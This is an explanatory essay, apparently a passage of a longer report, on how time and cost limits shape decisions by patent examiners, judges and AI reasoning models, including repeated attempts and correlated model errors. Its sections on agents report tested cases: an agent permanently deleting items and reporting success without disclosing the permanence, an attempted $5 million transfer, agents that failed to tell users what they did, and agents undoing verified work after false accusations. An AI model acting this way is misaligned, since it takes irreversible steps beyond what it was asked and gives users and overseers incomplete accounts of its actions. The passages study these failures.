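A dollar a minute is $60 an hour, close to the average American wage for programming. At that price, the person should accept a one in ten chance of being wrong, because lowering it would cost more than it saves. This gives Simon's rule a threshold, since a 90% chance of being right is good enough. If a minute costs one cent, the person thinks for almost four times as long and makes a hundredth as many mistakes. At $5 a minute, they may as well choose at random.

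The model's most important assumption is that more thought keeps helping. A referee who is missing a key document, or who believes a witness who is lying, can think all night without getting any closer to the right answer. If the chance of error falls from 50% towards 8% instead of towards zero, the best achievable error rate is 8% + ck/V. Cutting the cost of a minute from $1 to one cent then reduces the chance of error from 18% to 8.1%, which prevents about half the mistakes instead of 99%.

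The other assumptions matter less, but they are also optimistic. One is that every minute costs the same, although the fourth hour of a hard case is probably more tiring than the first. Another is that the person knows k, V and c in advance, although estimating them takes time too. The last is that the person who does the thinking also bears the consequences of a mistake, which is unusual in a court or a government office.

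The basic prediction, that people make more mistakes when they have less time for the same decision, is easy to test in principle. In the model, cutting the time from 16 minutes to 8 raises the chance of error from 10% to 22%.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

When the US patent office promotes its examiners, it gives them less time for each application. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) used this to study how time pressure affects their decisions. It followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012.

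A patent examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application, much of it searching earlier patents and publications to check that the invention is new and not obvious. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't give a reason for refusing it has to grant it. Running out of time should therefore increase wrongful grants more than wrongful refusals.

The allotted hours depend on the technical field and the examiner's government pay grade. A grade 7 examiner gets 45.1 hours for an application in artificial intelligence and 19.7 for one in compound tools. A grade 14 examiner gets 23.4 and 10.2 hours, a little over half as much. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with the same examiner at other grades, so differences in strictness between examiners can't explain the result. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical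 field, so senior examiners are unlikely to have received better inventions.

Examiners granted more patents after every promotion. By grade 14, their grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher than at grade 7. Adjusting separately for years of experience lowers the estimate to 10.3 points. Either figure is large, given that examiners granted 68% of all applications in the sample.

The extra patents also seem to have been worse. To show that an invention is obvious, an examiner often has to piece together several earlier documents, so these refusals take especially long. Obviousness accounted for 45% of the grounds for refusal on average, and its share fell by 5 points between grade 7 and grade 14. Frakes and Wasserman also looked at inventions whose owners had applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Both foreign offices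 accepted 44% of these American patents, and the rate was 7 points lower for patents from grade 14 examiners than for those from grade 7 examiners. The foreign offices make mistakes too, but there is no obvious reason for them to be harder on inventions that a recently promoted American had approved.

Examiners also have more experience and higher pay after a promotion, but neither explains the jumps in grant rates. People might become more lenient the longer they do a job, but grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell while the examiner stayed at the same grade. After more than eight years at grade 14, examiners' grant rate was about 5 percentage points lower than when they first reached it. Examiners also get pay rises within a grade, and those did not come with higher grant rates.

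Lighter supervision is a more serious rival explanation. The last two promotions allow examiners to sign off on some or all of their own decisions. Grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision, but Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors may informally check less after any promotion. Grant rates might then rise because examiners put in less effort, rather than because they run out of time. Frakes and Wasserman think this is less likely because obviousness refusals fell the most. That argument is rather weak, since an examiner avoiding effort would also drop the slowest work first. The fall in grant rates between promotions is better evidence, because lighter supervision would explain it only if supervisors relaxed their checks at each promotion and then gradually tightened them again.

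Time pressure is therefore the best explanation, although no one has tested it by changing only the hours. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office would grant 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as a grade 7 examiner. The office would also have to hire more examiners or let applicants wait longer. By their rough calculation, the savings from fewer patent lawsuits would more than cover the extra salaries. Longer waits would have their own drawbacks, so it remains unclear whether the present schedule is a sensible compromise.

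### Appeals courts with more cases

When a court gets more cases but no more staff, it has less time for each case. In 2002 the US Department of Justice set out to clear a backlog of some 56,000 immigration cases. Its Board of Immigration Appeals let single members decide most cases, often without giving reasons, and roughly doubled its output. Many more immigrants then appealed to the federal courts. Most of these appeals went to two regional courts, the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which includes California. Each court's caseload rose by over 40%.

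Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, studied how immigration appeals affected people with unrelated civil appeals, which include disputes over contracts, discrimination and copyright. He measured how often the appeals court overturned at least part of the lower court's ruling or sent the case back, and compared the results with those of nine other regional courts. Immigration appeals skip the lower courts, so they could not have affected the civil cases by overloading lower-court judges. They probably did so by taking up the time of judges and staff at the appeals court.

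Three years after the surge began, the reversal rate had fallen by about 4 percentage points in both courts, from about 10% in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth. People bringing civil appeals had therefore lost roughly a third of their chance of success. Rates in the comparison courts stayed fairly flat.

An earlier crisis in the Second Circuit provides a second test. By the spring of 1998, five of its 13 judgeships were vacant because the Senate would not confirm replacements. The reversal rate fell as the vacancies built up and recovered after new judges filled four of them later that year. Politics is a poor explanation, because most of the departing judges were Republican appointees and all the new ones were Democratic appointees. Both changes moved the court in the same political direction, yet the reversal rate fell after the first and rose after the second.

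Huang also considered whether the civil cases had changed. The number of civil appeals declined slowly and smoothly, as it did in the other courts. Reversals still fell when he left out cases in which a party had no lawyer, and when he also left out cases involving the federal government, whose lawyers were busy with the immigration appeals. The drop in reversals grew for several years, whereas any disruption to the court in New York from the attacks of September 11 should have faded.

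The surge affected only two courts, and statistical tests on so few courts tend to make results look more certain than they are. Something else could have caused the change in both. The vacancy crisis makes this less likely, because it changed the number of judges instead of the number of cases and had a similar effect. Huang warns against assuming that any 40% increase in work would have the same result. He had no information on individual judges and did not know whether the change came from them, their clerks or the way the court sorted its cases.

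It is also unclear whether the busier courts made more mistakes, because Huang has no outside check like the European and Japanese offices in the patent study. He suggests that deferring to the lower court could be a sensible response to overwork. A trial judge has spent days on a case, and an appeals judge with an hour to spare may be less likely to decide it correctly. A resource-rational judge would then overrule the trial judge less often, although some people would lose appeals they would have won in a quieter year.

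### Parole before and after lunch

The best-known study of tired judges is much less convincing. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined parole hearings in Israel. It covered more than 1,000 decisions that eight experienced judges made on 50 days over ten months, according to Columbia Business School's *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011). Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. Danziger and colleagues found that the judges ruled in favour of about 65% of prisoners at the start of a session and nearly zero by the end, and that the rate returned to about 65% after the break.

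One criticism is that the result is only evidence about tiredness or hunger if the prisoners at the end of a session had as good a case as those at the start. That would be false if, for example, prisoners without lawyers tended to come last. The judges also chose when to take breaks. If granting parole takes longer than refusing it, and a judge prefers not to begin a long case just before lunch, the last few cases will mostly be refusals even if the judge is wide awake.

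Critics also find the effect too large to believe. Halving a patent examiner's hours changed the grant rate by 10 to 19 points, and a 40% surge in cases changed reversal rates by about 4 points. A drop of around 65 points would mean that a few hours without a snack affect decisions at least three times as much as halving the time for each case. If experienced professionals were that sensitive to hunger, hospitals and airports would be much more dangerous around noon. The final points in the graph are also less reliable. National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch* notes that sessions varied in length, so the figures for late in a session are based on fewer cases, and that on most days the rate did not quite reach zero.

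The parole study doesn't measure the effect of having less time for a case, because the judges could have spent as long on the last prisoner as on the first. Judges may well get less careful as a session goes on, but the study can't establish how much.

### Who pays for the time and who pays for the mistake

In the stopping model, one person spends the time and bears the consequences of a wrong decision. But a patent examiner's employer pays for the examiner's hours, and the public bears the consequences of a bad patent. The examiner has a quota to meet, and a refusal takes longer to write than an approval, so the examiner may well stop searching earlier than the public would like.

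The same thing could happen to a referee whose mistake costs a claimant $100 but costs the referee only the equivalent of $40, through embarrassment or a poor performance review. If the referee counts only that $40 and values a minute at $1, they should stop after 7 minutes, with a 25% chance of error, instead of after 16 minutes, with a 10% chance. At $20 or less, they shouldn't think about the case at all. Most referees presumably also care about what happens to claimants, and offices use reviews and appeals to make careless decisions more costly to the people who make them.

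None of these studies measured how much the decision-makers cared or what they stood to lose. Frakes and Wasserman have good evidence that the number of hours the patent office allots matters, but they don't know whether an examiner who would personally suffer from a bad patent would have used the same hours better. Huang's judges had more cases, but their personal stake in each one did not obviously change.

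A study would have to vary what people stand to lose, while giving them the same amount of time, to separate the effect of stakes from the effect of time. Until someone does this, it is hard to say whether people are careful because their time is limited and their own, or whether anyone with enough time and a reason to get the answer right would do as well.

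## How does an AI system decide when another attempt costs little?

In the stopping model, thinking longer is worthwhile when time costs less, and computation often costs much less than a person's time. An AI system can use more computation to write a longer chain of reasoning before answering, or to make many separate attempts and keep one.

Reasoning models are language models that developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. Each step becomes part of the text the model works from, so the model can build on a partial result or go back to a mistake. The model writes the steps one after another, so a chain of steps ten times as long takes roughly ten times as long to produce. Separate attempts can run at the same time, so twenty may take little longer than one, but the model can't use the results of one attempt in another while they run.

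*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared one long attempt with several short ones on theorems whose proofs software can check. On one set, a model that reasoned at length and answered once proved 34.8% of the theorems. When the model skipped the reasoning and made several short attempts, it proved 36.4%, with about a quarter of the tokens and less than a sixth of the waiting time. The checking software was needed to pick out a correct proof from the short attempts.

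### Who sets the reasoning budget

Customers can usually choose how much a model reasons. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI offers effort settings from "none" to "max" and bills the reasoning as output, while Google's Gemini models have a thinking level whose lowest setting keeps delay and cost down. Many freely available models use the highest setting unless the user changes it. With GPT-5, software can also choose, sending each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model depending on how complex the request looks.

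The reasoning effort setting can greatly change the cost of running a model. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* tested whether agents' choices change with the way options are presented, for example when one is already selected as the default. In that test, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium effort. More reasoning did make the strongest models harder to sway.

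On other models, the same kind of setting has much less effect. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran two open OpenAI models at low, medium and high effort. On arithmetic, the number of reasoning tokens hardly changed. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting is an upper limit, and that training determines how much the model writes about each problem. A customer who chooses high effort for an easy sum may therefore get the same short answer as at low effort.

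A limit fixed in advance is a crude stopping rule. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) describes methods that decide whether to stop while the reasoning is under way. This is closer to what the person in the stopping model does, although software still has to estimate whether more reasoning would help.

### What training rewards

Developers usually teach models to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. If the reward also includes a charge for length, it might look like this:

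reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − λ × tokens

Here λ (lambda) is the charge per token, which corresponds to the cost of a minute in the stopping model. If λ is 0.00001, another 1,000 tokens cost 0.01 and are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than one percentage point. If λ is zero, they are worth writing if they raise that chance at all.

Some researchers train models with rewards that control length. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, describe training that aims only at accuracy, and ask whether models can learn to use fewer tokens without being explicitly rewarded for it. Such training still limits the length of an attempt. During training, the open Olmo 3 reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens per attempt and could not exceed 32,768, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). If the reward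 doesn't penalise tokens below the cap, it gives a model no reason to stop early on a problem it is unlikely to solve.

### Models and people on the same problems

De Varda and colleagues showed in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025) that models tend to reason longest about the problems that take people longest. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they gave people and reasoning models the same problems, of seven types. They timed the people to the millisecond and counted the models' reasoning tokens, because a model's running time depends too much on its hardware. Arithmetic took both people and models the least effort, and puzzles in which the solver works out a rule for transforming coloured grids took the most.

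For the model DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation between token counts and human response times was 0.57 within a type of problem and 0.97 across types, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Within a type, token counts therefore account for roughly a third of the variation in people's times. The correlation across types is weaker evidence than it appears because it is based on only seven points.

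In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) suggest that models may simply have learned to write more about problems that look hard, because harder problems came with longer examples in their training data. When they changed the length of one model's reasoning or removed it, accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much when adding two-digit numbers as when adding one-digit numbers, although people find two-digit addition harder.

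The objection about arithmetic seems weaker than the one about accuracy. Vankov and colleagues used 12 sums, while Hu and Wang used 168 and found that the harder kind produced more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, although some of the differences were small. The finding about accuracy is more of a problem for anyone paying by the token. If a model does as well without its reasoning, the reasoning may be unnecessary even if it gets longer on harder problems.

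The match is also weaker on some other problems. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, asked 120 people and several models to choose the better explanation of events in very short stories. After adjusting for text length, the correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for reasoning models, compared with 0.20 for a model without special training in reasoning.

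People and models differ more clearly in when they stop. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed the data on the coloured grids and compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. Some people seem to save time by giving up early on a puzzle they don't expect to solve, while others keep going and sometimes succeed. Training without a penalty for length doesn't reward a model for giving up.

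The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the results compare different models rather than repeated attempts by one model. A second task gave a similar result. On a third task, about relations between objects, Wang analysed people and models separately and found that successful attempts were longer in both groups, but each model had made only five to eight mistakes.

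### Reasoning too long and stopping too early

More reasoning can also make answers worse. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning and then falls. Reasoning models can write tens or hundreds of times as much as an ordinary model on trivial problems, for little gain, and still reason too little about hard ones.

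In *DyCon* (2026), the right answer typically first appeared about a third of the way through the reasoning of one model, QwQ-32B. The researchers could recognise it immediately because they already knew it, but the model had no answer key. Some of its later steps may have been useful checks, so this result doesn't show that the model could have skipped the other two thirds.

A long chain can also contain too little thought about any one idea. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites research in which wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. The wrong answers were therefore about 3.3 times as long with 5.2 times as many switches. They were longer because the models kept starting new lines of thought, each roughly a third shorter than those in the right answers.

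The length of a search is still a poor test of whether its answer is right. *How AI agents search* found that agents' correct answers usually followed shorter and less repetitive searches, but the effects were mostly small and some agents did not show them. A customer who rejected every answer from a long search would lose many correct ones.

### The value of repetition

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

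1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 41% after five attempts and 88% after 20. It takes 44 attempts to reach 99%. Repeated attempts can make an unreliable system quite dependable, if each one costs little enough.

The formula requires attempts to differ. Suppose a model solves ten of 100 problems on its first attempt. If it had a 10% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, 20 attempts at each would solve about 88. But if it always solves the same ten and never the others, 20 attempts will still solve ten. The success rate on a single attempt is 10% in both cases, so the operator can't tell from it whether repetition is worthwhile.

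Repeated runs of real models give results between those expected from independent runs and from identical ones. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard problems in each of two runs, and eight in total. Two independent runs with an equal chance on every problem would have solved about 11, and two identical runs would have solved six. The second run therefore added two problems, less than half of the roughly five expected in the independent case.

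The operator also needs a way to recognise a right answer. If each answer has a 10% chance of being right, picking one of 20 at random still gives a 10% chance. Choosing the most common answer works if the right one comes up more often than any particular wrong one. If the right answer appears 10% of the time and the same mistake appears 30%, more attempts make the operator more likely to choose the mistake.

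An imperfect checker sets a limit of its own. If it accepts every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, and the system stops at the first answer it accepts, that answer is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, and a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. About 69% of the accepted answers will then be right. On a harder problem, where each attempt has a 1% chance, the figure falls to 17%. More attempts don't improve either figure, because on average they increase the accepted right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

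### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics has an unusually good checker, because software can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. In September 2026 Epoch AI used Lean to test five AI models on questions from Paul Erdős, a mathematician who left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, picked 68 open problems that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

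A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, disproving one in 15 hours for $218 and proving the other in 16 hours for $247. The other four models settled none. The whole run with Astra cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

The run also tested a bigger budget by accident. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI used those of an older model, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that attempts that seemed to use up $300 had really cost $545 to $572. The extra money produced one more solution, at $405, which they left out of the score. Astra might have worked differently if it had been given its real budget, but nearly doubling the money increased the number of solutions by little more than luck could explain.

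Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, less systematically and often with larger budgets. Including the first run, Astra solved five problems at least once, and the total cost rose to over $220,000.

| Problem number | Attempts | Successes | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 | 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 | 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 3 | 1 | $363 |
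| 571 | 3 | 1 | $617 |
| 56 others | 172 | 0 | none |

Repeated attempts helped with problems 1, 548 and 571, where a single attempt could easily have failed. They didn't help with the 56 problems in the last row, where all 172 attempts failed. If Astra had a 10% chance on each of those attempts, the probability of that many failures in a row would be about one in 70 million. Its average chance was probably below 2%. Across the whole table, 14 of 192 attempts succeeded, about 7%. If that chance had been the same for every problem, Astra would have solved about a dozen instead of five.

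The 14 successes cost about $4,600 in total, so roughly 98% of the money went on failures. In August, OpenAI reported that Astra had solved ten open problems with about $2,000 worth of tokens, according to a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Adamczewski and Bloom object that companies announcing such results don't disclose how many problems they tried. Without that number, readers can't work out the average cost of a solution.

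Even this checker has drawbacks. A model can find a correct argument but run out of money before it finishes translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages, and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines of code. The checker also has to resist cheating, because a system that makes many attempts may find a way to pass without a proof. Epoch AI's checker therefore ran in a separate container with no network access and rejected any proof of an altered statement.

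The 56 problems were not necessarily impossible for AI. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. After a run of failures, it may be better to spend the next $300 on a different system than on another attempt with the same one.

### When a failed attempt can't be undone

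Astra's failures cost Epoch AI money but did no other harm. A model in a sealed container can write a thousand bad proofs, and each new attempt starts from the same place as the first. An agent with access to a company's files or bank account may not get a second attempt. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts a chatbot's wrong answer, which a user can notice and ignore, with an agent's wrong action, which may have permanently changed something and can limit what anyone can do next.

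The formula for repeated success also applies to harm. If each attempt has a probability q of causing permanent harm, the probability that n attempts cause it at least once is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For q = 1%, this probability is 18% after 20 attempts and 63% after 100.

Another attempt is worth making if

pV > c + qH,

where V is the value of success, c the cost of the attempt and H the cost of the harm. Take an attempt with a 10% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 1% chance of destroying records worth $50,000. The expected gain is $100 and the expected harm is $500. Free computation would make c zero, but the attempt would still be a bad idea. In a test environment H is close to zero, so only c matters, and a habit of trying things until one works is sensible. An agent that brings the same habit to live records is ignoring the larger cost.

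Cheap computation should make agents more careful before a permanent step, because an agent can usually search the records again or try the change on a copy for a few cents. Under the stopping model, it should keep checking much longer than a person would, as long as the checks still reveal something. Asking the user costs more but is often worth it. If a question takes a minute of the user's time, worth $1, the agent should ask before a $5 million transfer unless the chance of a mistake is below one in five million.

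### How agents treat irreversible steps

Agents do not always ask before acting. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which an instruction to archive certain items grew into one to delete a great many. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the deletion and reported success without mentioning that it was permanent. In another test, an agent attempted a $5 million transfer, which failed only because the account did not have enough money. A score based on the final balance would have counted the attempt as safe. These failures were selected, so they show that the behaviour occurs but not how common it is.

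*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) compared how 13 agents handled reversible and irreversible versions of the same kind of action, in situations where they could easily act on incomplete information. In one situation, four agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. In another, the difference was 29 to 38 points for three agents. At least some agents therefore respond to whether an action can be undone, although most did not show a difference that large in either situation.

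Reversibility only helps if someone knows there is something to reverse. In one situation, 12 agents took the reversible action at least once, and 11 of them told the user at most half of those times. When the action was irreversible, one model, Qwen3.5-27B, often mentioned that a second record also matched the request, but only after cancelling the first.

Agents can also destroy good work by trying to fix it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how agents respond when a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. They often accepted the accusation and undid work they had already verified. The researchers then added software that blocked deletions and reversals until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time. In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and another model, this cut unnecessary corrections by about 72%. A written instruction to find evidence first, without any blocking,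 cut them by roughly two thirds.

The gate worked mainly by stopping agents that wrongly admitted fault from going on to delete files, and did less to prevent the admissions themselves. Preventing the deletion is what matters most when the files have no backup. However, the gate's designers must know in advance which actions to block, and an undo button doesn't reliably show that an action is safe to allow. A benefits office can restore a claimant's payments the next day, but that may be too late if the rent was due that morning.

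## What changes when one model makes millions of decisions?

A language model's decision in one case works as a rule, even if nobody wrote the rule down, because all the model's copies share the same parameters and tend to answer the same message in the same way. If the model accepts a claimant's unlikely story once, it will probably accept it from everyone who types it, whereas a referee who believes the story decides only that claimant's case. The copies won't always agree, because models produce tokens with some randomness.

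### One message from a thousand users

Anthropic trains Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of how the company wants Claude to behave. The document calls Claude's decisions about how to respond "more like policies than individual choices". It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the best response to all of them.

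One example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Claude can answer it because most people who ask are probably curious or want to avoid an accident, and the few who mean harm would gain little from information that is easy to find elsewhere. Claude should be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making the gas, because that is more plainly a request for something harmful.

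A pharmacist who gets an odd question can look at the customer and ask what it is for. Claude usually can't check who is asking, and two identical messages give it no way to treat their senders differently. Suppose a fraction h of the senders would misuse the answer, each doing extra harm H, while each of the others gains a benefit B. Answering does more good than harm if

(1 − h)B > hH.

Suppose 1,000 people send Claude the same question. If one of them would misuse the answer and each of the other 999 gains $1 from it, Claude should answer as long as the misuse does less than $999 of extra harm. The extra harm is small for questions about household chemicals. It could be enormous for a biological weapon, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse real help with one even when the person is probably doing legitimate work, such as vaccine research. Askell and colleagues say that some requests are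 too dangerous to grant even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt others.

The number of users does not appear in the inequality, so a pharmacist who knew only h, B and H would make the same choice for a single customer. But the pharmacist will probably never meet the one customer in 1,000 who means harm, whereas a model that answers the question a million times will meet about a thousand of them. Anthropic therefore can't rely on luck if it has misjudged H. Someone who finds a wording that gets past a refusal can also share it, which raises h for that wording.

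Askell and colleagues also cite scale as one reason for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own. In their example, Claude finds evidence during a task that the company using it is committing a massive fraud. They prefer Claude to raise concerns or stop work rather than take drastic action by itself, partly because its errors can be "duplicated across conversations" and become harder to correct. An accountant who mistakes an innocent bookkeeping habit for fraud might report one client, while a model that makes the same mistake might report every company that has the habit.

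Askell and colleagues apply similar reasoning to opinions. Because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. All of this describes Anthropic's aims, and the company acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not match them.

### One harmful action in 10,000

Suppose a person and an AI agent both take one harmful action in every 10,000. A person who takes 50 actions a day causes harm about once in 200 days. If a thousand agents each take 5,000 actions a day, they take five million in total and cause harm about 500 times a day. That is 100,000 times as often as the person, because there are 1,000 times as many agents and each acts 100 times as often.

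To cause harm only once in 200 days, the agents would need an error rate of one in a billion, which would be very hard to confirm. A tester who runs n independent trials without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and confirming one in a billion takes about three billion, which would occupy all 1,000 agents for 600 days.

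An average of 500 harmful actions a day can also result from very different patterns. If each action goes wrong independently, almost every day will have between 430 and 570 harmful actions, and the operator can hire enough people to deal with them. If instead the agents normally make no mistakes, but a faulty update makes every action harmful on one day in 10,000, the long-run average is still 500 a day. The operator would then typically see no harm for many years, followed by five million harmful actions in one day.

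### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Averaging many people's separate estimates of the same quantity reduces error only to the extent that they make different mistakes. When some guess too high and others too low, much of the error cancels out, but a mistake they all make stays in the average no matter how many people take part.

The correlation between two deciders' errors, r, measures how far they make the same mistakes. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If s² is the variance of one decider's error, a measure of how widely the errors spread, then the average error of n deciders has a variance of

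s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

Each decider's error is the sum of a shared part, with variance rs², and a private part, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging over n deciders divides the variance of the private part by n but does not change the shared part.

For example, an insurer might ask 1,000 assessors to value a damaged house, each with a typical error (s) of $10,000:

| Correlation (r) | Variance of the average error | Typical error of the average | Independent assessors who would do as well |
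|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001s² | $300 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.011s² | $1,000 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 0.1s² | $3,200 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.8s² | $8,900 | 1.25 |
| 1 | s² | $10,000 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.8, asking 1,000 assessors is hardly better than asking one. Even at a correlation of 0.01, 1,000 assessors are only about as useful as 100 independent ones. The formula assumes that all the assessors are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation, but the basic problem would remain if their accuracy varied.

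If a claimant's case is decided only once, the chance of a wrong ruling depends on the decider's accuracy, and correlation between errors makes no difference. Correlation does matter to a state that adds up thousands of rulings to forecast what it will pay in benefits. It also matters to anyone who gets a second decision from a different decider, because a second opinion helps little if it repeats the first one's errors.

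### The benefits of consistency

People disagree a great deal when they judge the same case. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call this unwanted variation "noise". They describe a study in which 208 American federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 imaginary defendants. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by 3.8 years on average. At an insurance company, executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%.

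If an agency replaced its referees with one model, a claimant's result would no longer depend on which referee heard the case. Some noise would remain, because the way someone presents the options can change what a model chooses, as the earlier tests of nudges showed. Two claimants with the same facts but different lawyers might still get different rulings.

Consistency is also different from accuracy. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide the average squared error into two parts:

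average squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is the average error. Suppose an office's referees overpay and underpay claimants equally often, typically by $1,000. A model that underpays everyone by exactly $1,000 has the same average squared error, all of it bias. The office would have swapped a lottery for a consistent mistake. Getting rid of noise improves decisions only if the bias doesn't grow to replace it.

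A single model is much easier to test than a large group of referees. An agency would need 300,000 hours, or nearly four working lives, to find out how 1,000 referees would each rule on the same 100 appeals at three hours a ruling. To test a model, it would need 100 drafts and people to check them. Mistakes are also easier to correct in a model. An office that finds a common mistake among its referees has to retrain them all, and some may forget the training, whereas a model's developer can correct every copy with one update, though a bad update would reach every copy just as quickly.

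The best-known evidence that one algorithm might do better than many human deciders predates today's language models. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions in New York City, where judges decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail. They trained a program on past cases to predict who would fail to appear in court. In their simulations, releasing defendants according to its predictions could have cut these failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no more failures.

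Nobody knows what the defendants in jail would have done if a judge had released them, so Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared lenient and strict judges who received similar cases. They also found that a program trained only to imitate the judges made better decisions than the judges did, which suggests that some of the judges' errors came from inconsistency. But the gains come from a simulation with a program built for one prediction, so they are weak evidence about how well a language model would decide benefit appeals.

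### Different models, similar mistakes

If one model's errors repeat across all its copies, an obvious precaution is to buy models from several companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models make different mistakes. They used answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and HuggingFace (349 models, 12,032 questions). For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

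On Helm, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A customer who bought both for safety would have seen them disagree on almost none of those questions.

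More accurate models had more similar errors. On Helm, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would share about 74% of their mistakes, according to the paper's regression. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. On HuggingFace, coming from the same company added about seven points and sharing a basic design added about eight, while the same increase in accuracy added five. Changing supplier may therefore reduce shared mistakes, but probably by less than a buyer would hope.

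Some of the agreement may be harmless. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and capable models may all choose the same one. The answer key could also be wrong, so that good models all give the right answer and the leaderboard records a shared mistake. This could partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy. Even so, almost every pair agreed more often than chance would predict, and accuracy can't explain why models of the same design agree more. The tested models are now at least a year old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions, but those mistakes could well be more alike.

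Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They measured a model's error as the difference between its rating and a person's. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. By the formula for the variance of an average, 20 models with that correlation are equivalent to only one and a half independent ones. That figure of 0.65 is probably too high, because any mistake in the person's rating counts as an error for all the models. Even if the true correlation were 0.3, the 20 models would be equivalent to only about three independent ones.

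When AI systems share the same errors, they are worse at catching each other's mistakes. Switching models after a run of failures also helps less, unless the second model has different weaknesses, which is hard to know in advance.

### Turned down everywhere

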